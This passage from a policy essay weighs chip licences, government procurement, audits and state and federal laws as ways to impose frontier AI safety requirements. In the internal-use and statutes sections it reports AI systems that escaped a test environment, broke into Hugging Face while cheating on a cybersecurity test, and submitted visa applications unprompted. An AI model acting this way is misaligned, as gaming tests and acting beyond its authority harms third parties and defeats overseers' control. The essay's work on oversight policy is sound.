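Chips are in some ways easier to regulate than models. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and officials can count them, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly. A chip licence also takes effect before anyone can start training a dangerous model. An operator whose data centre is already approved has less reason to do what the regulator asks, like the pesticide makers in Parrillo's study. But operators need newer chips every few years, so the threat of future export restrictions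 still gives officials some influence over them.

The licence is weak for frontier safety because it binds the chip supplier and the data centre operator, while the developer often only rents from the operator. An operator could include a testing requirement in its rental contracts, but it lacks the expertise to judge the results and has little wish to offend its largest customer. The leading American developers also train mostly in the United States, where they need no export licence for their chips, and the November rule largely exempts American-owned data centres in the five added countries from its new requirement. The licence therefore constrains foreign operators and Chinese companies most, and the developers of the most capable models much less.

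That gap is narrower when a developer builds its own site. OpenAI is involved in a large data centre near Sydney, and Anthropic backs the one in Western Downs, so conditions on those projects could reach both companies directly. But the officials who approve buildings know about water and traffic, and a local council is poorly placed to judge whether a biology evaluation was good enough. At most, it could check that the developer had a certificate from someone qualified to judge the evaluation.

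Chip conditions are also easy to trade away. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, and in return China suspended its export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The following month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, sales that officials had until then normally refused.

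Even BIS, the agency in charge, does not fully control the terms. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. A data centre operator that spends $20 million to meet a licence condition may find a year later that officials have dropped the condition for reasons unrelated to security.

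## Whether these levers can carry frontier safety requirements

A chip licence binds the operator of a data centre, but the developer training a frontier model there may only be renting. The other levers also have gaps, which vary by safety requirement. Six requirements recur in proposals for frontier models: evaluation before release, incident reporting, protection of model weights, outside audit, limits on a developer's own use of a model, and a power to stop a release. No case has fully delivered any of them.

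| Requirement | Closest case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | EU code of practice | Official approval before release, and a limit on risk that the developer doesn't choose itself |
| Incident reporting | EU code of practice | Clear coverage of near misses and of incidents during testing |
| Weight security | EU code of practice | Routine inspection by officials |
| Outside audit | CMMC Level 2 in the United States | Any check on what a model can do, and permanence: the Pentagon suspended the audits in July 2026 |
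| Limits on internal use | EU code of practice, which calls for tests during training | A specific limit on what a developer may do with an unreleased model |
| Power to stop a release | China's filing system | Tests for weapons or hacking, and any hold on models that never become a public service in mainland China |

The European code comes closest on four of the six, and it depends least on a government's power as a customer, because the AI Act backs it with duties and fines. This is a reason not to rely on purchasing alone.

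### Which requirements suit a contract

American officials get access to the model itself before customers do, which European officials usually don't. But developers grant that access voluntarily, and the June 2026 order covers only hacking. Making access compulsory wouldn't settle the matter. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a testing gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, and CAISI has about $10 million a year. The institute also asks whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors. With roughly five frontier labs to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent.

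Incident reporting is easier to write into a contract, because a deadline in hours is hard to dispute. GSA's clause sets such a deadline, but it applies to violations of the clause itself, which mostly covers government data. In October 2026 the White House tried to get wider reporting without a contract. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting later that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the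 Pentagon under secretary, is to build the reporting system.

Weight security is probably the frontier safety requirement best suited to a contract. The Pentagon doesn't want anyone to steal or tamper with a model it relies on, so its interests largely match the public's. An inspector can also check a server room or an access log. Congress has told the Pentagon to write such terms under Section 1513, but it set no deadline, and the European code is already in force.

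CMMC showed that a purchasing condition can create demand for outside inspectors, with 1,666 Level 2 certifications in eight months. Those inspectors checked computer security, not what a model could do. The White House Accord is meant to fill that gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed that by December 31, 2026, they will hire external auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

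Under the voluntary safety pact, auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A model could pass that test and still be dangerous if its designers intended it to have dangerous capabilities. The companies also choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to this and proposes a federal body, funded by fees that companies opt into, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, prefers a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A purchasing rule could work with either design, since an agency only needs to ask for the auditor's report.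 But if developers choose among competing auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, so I expect a rule to be more effective where someone else assigns them.

A developer's own use of a model is the hardest of the six to reach. According to Spencer Fane, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and one of them was an unreleased prototype. A contract covers what the government buys, and nobody had bought the prototype. An agency could refuse to deal with any developer that lacked internal controls, but courts are likely to scrutinize a condition more closely the less it relates to the product being sold. In the Accord, the companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That commitment addresses the problem but gives no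 one a remedy if a company breaks it.

A purchaser can decline to buy a model but cannot stop its release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the June order does not authorize the US government to approve or block a launch either. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to take two models off the market, giving Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

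### Are government sales large enough?

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. A contract that size would equal about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

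Even this may be too generous, because actual payments can fall well short of the ceiling, and Tillipman gives no figure for them.

Indirect sales make government purchasing a stronger lever than direct sales alone would. The military also uses Claude through Maven, a system that Palantir sells, and the price the Pentagon pays Palantir doesn't show how much Anthropic receives. Civilian agencies buy AI through resellers, and contractors use it to do government work. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that waiting 30 days for tests costs a developer 3% of one month's revenue, or $125 million for a company of OpenAI's size. Direct sales of $100 million a year wouldn't cover that even if all of it were profit. If indirect sales brought the total to $1 billion, and half of that were profit, the profit would be four times the cost of one such wait a year.

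So the objection is strong against requirements that delay a product, but not against cheap ones. Filing an incident report or naming an auditor costs a large developer almost nothing, and it would be odd to give up $100 million a year to avoid it. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same $100 million is a fifth of the business, so purchasing rules put the most pressure on smaller firms and on companies that build products on other companies' models, and the least on the firms with the most dangerous models.

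### Do requirements spread to private buyers?

If government sales are small, a purchasing requirement has to spread to private buyers to matter. The accessibility form under Section 508 did reach them, but universities had legal duties of their own, so it is hard to tell how much federal purchasing contributed. The effect is easier to measure in construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required green design in their own public buildings but did not require it of private developers. Most of these policies specified LEED, a voluntary certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council.

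The study began with data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green policies tend to be bigger, richer and greener already, so comparing them with all other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched them to cities with similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars, a stand-in for how much residents cared about the environment. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without.

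| Measure | Cities with a policy | Cities next door |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations per year of the policy | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Increase, as the study reports it | 30% | 12% |
| Before-and-after comparison | Positive, not statistically significant | Positive and significant |

The percentages need care because the 30% figure compares a yearly gain of 2.1 buildings with an average total of 7.4 over the whole period. Registration also shows only that a developer intended to seek the certificate. The result for neighbouring cities is more persuasive than its size suggests, because their officials had no such policy and so no obvious reason to favour green projects when issuing permits. Some spread seems real, but the evidence for the adopting cities is weaker than the 30% figure implies.

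Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which builders were waiting for architects and contractors who understood LEED, and those professionals were waiting for customers. A guaranteed public customer gave the professionals a reason to qualify. Cities with a policy gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than matched cities without one, though the difference only just meets a loose threshold for statistical significance.

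These results may not carry over to frontier AI. The study warns against extending them to markets where the government buys little, where the investment has few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. Government accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction but, judging by the Pentagon figure, it accounts for well under 1% of a leading AI developer's revenue. Certified buildings also rented for 3% to 5% more, while a company that licenses a chatbot gains no comparable benefit from knowing that it was tested to see whether it would help someone make nerve agents.

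The remaining condition holds, because standards for auditing frontier models are as unsettled as LEED was in 2001. I therefore think auditors are the part most likely to spread. Few firms will train people to examine frontier models until somebody pays for it, and a federal requirement could create the first steady demand. A Singaporean bank that wanted evidence about its supplier could then hire the same auditors. But private buyers have much less reason to ask how a developer uses its own unreleased models.

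### What one administration adds, another can remove

Gene synthesis screening went through the whole cycle in fifteen years. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and someone could order the pieces of a dangerous virus the same way. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. The US government first recommended screening as a voluntary practice in 2010, and industry wrote its own standards, which it updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

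President Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House science office (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It gave agencies that fund research 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened. No law required DNA companies to screen, but those that didn't would lose customers with federal grants. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the same condition.

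On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August. The office had still not replaced it by July 2026, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, promises an update once a new version exists. Under the old framework, the rules on what providers must look for were due to change on October 13, 2026, according to an explanatory page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A DNA company planning for that date had no way of knowing whether the change would have any effect.

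I find this the most serious objection because an order left the requirement's status unresolved even though the threat was plain, the requirement cost little, and hardly anyone opposed its aim. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside inspections in a day, and the Trump administration dropped the chip diffusion rule before its security baseline took effect.

Two things partly offset the risk that a lever is withdrawn. First, the industry had screening standards before the grant condition, so companies that believed in them could continue after it ended, and developers that already test their models for weapons risks may do the same. Second, some levers last long enough to become law. FedRAMP ran on a White House memo for eleven years before Congress put it into statute. It helped that agencies and providers both saved work by using FedRAMP, which gave it defenders. A safety test whose benefits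 go to the general public has fewer people inside government with a daily reason to protect it.

### Secrecy and the right to object

The secret framework for covered frontier models is one of several schemes whose terms are hard to know or contest. The Commerce Department's letter ending Anthropic's shutdown contains no criteria for reimposing the restrictions and no procedure for contesting a decision to do so, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic's customers, whose own products had stopped working, got no notice and had no say. In August five senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use against risky models and how a company could seek reconsideration.

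Some contracts protect suppliers less than people assume. Anthropic's 2025 deal with the Pentagon was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement outside the main federal purchasing rules. Tillipman notes that the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so a supplier has only the dispute procedure it negotiated.

But none of this is inherent in purchasing. GSA published its draft AI clauses and changed them after hearing objections. Officials could also publish the terms of the testing scheme without revealing any test questions.

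Publishing would help developers more than anyone else. The people a dangerous model might injure are not parties to the contract, so they can't protest an award or sue over a breach. Giving suppliers better rights of appeal could leave those people slightly worse off, since suppliers would appeal only for weaker requirements.

### One lever, opposite aims

In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on its models, and a few months later the Commerce Department pressed it to add safeguards. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the blacklisting, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and will design the system through which developers report their models' misbehaviour. Even if he designs it well, a developer that fell out with him over usage limits might hesitate to send him a candid account of a near miss.

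Defenders of purchasing could reply that any government power, including legislation, can be used to require companies to weaken their safeguards. But a legislature has to vote on such a requirement in public, while Hegseth changed the Pentagon's policy on usage limits with a memo.

Careful drafting reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The phrase "reliable and controllable" can justify dropping either a reckless supplier or a cautious one, as the June national security memorandum showed. A requirement that CAISI have access to a model 30 days before release is much harder to misuse, because there is only one way to satisfy it and compliance doesn't depend on the official's opinion of the company.

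### What statutes reach

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's escapes. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the coalition credited developers with progress on transparency but said their commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." It asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

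New York, California and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois. The table compares these laws with the three bills that were before Congress in early December, based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

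| Law or bill | Status | What it reaches that a contract can't | Did voluntary practice come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with no government customers, who must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for published frameworks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers (over $500 million in revenue), with reports of critical safety incidents due within 72 hours | Yes, for published frameworks |
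| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | No, the law came before the Accord |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Bill | Outside verification across the industry, without binding safety standards | Partly |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before an advanced model's release | Yes, testing agreements since 2024 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal use, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability to third parties | Hardly at all |

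State laws apply to a developer whether or not it sells to the state, so a developer can't escape them by giving up a customer, as it can with contract terms. But the penalties for breaking them aren't necessarily larger. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes, while losing a contract with a $200 million ceiling could cost a developer far more.

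Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of practice leading the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus forming around them, even as the federal government was opposing state regulation. By the time California's law took effect, developers had already described their risk management in the Hiroshima reports and promised frameworks under the European code. This probably made legislation easier, because lawmakers could ask for a document that most of the leading companies already had. For audits, the law came first. Illinois enacted its requirement in July 2026, two months before the Accord, so at least some of the companies that promised to hire auditors were already legally required to have them by 2028.

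Congress has moved quickly too. In June, the draft Great American AI Act paired transparency duties for large developers with a voluntary federal testing programme and a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but judged it worse than nothing because of the override. The original FRONTIER Act followed in July with independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Still, the June draft suggests that statutes are not safe from reversal, since it would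 have overridden state protections in a single vote.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to fill the gaps that purchasing leaves. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the break-in, so a rule like this would help a victim in its position when a purchasing clause could not.

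MONITOR's approval requirement would be a licence in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the administration already does, which is fair given how far the scheme had drifted from being voluntary. It would also give companies a written law and, depending on the final text, a decision they could contest.

A new law would still need people to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about CAISI's capacity applies even more to stationing evaluators inside every major lab. The EU began enforcing its own rules with 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The institute considers liability for severe harm the part that would give the other obligations consequences, and liability depends less on how many inspectors the government can hire.

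Timing is the other difficulty. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once. If Congress passed it in early 2027, developers would not face the main requirements until the second half of 2028. GSA took about seven months to bring a clause from first draft into force. In the meantime, GSA could ask suppliers three questions that a developer could answer in an afternoon: whether the developer of their model gave CAISI access before release, who audited the developer, and whether the developer will report within 72 hours if a model escapes its controls.
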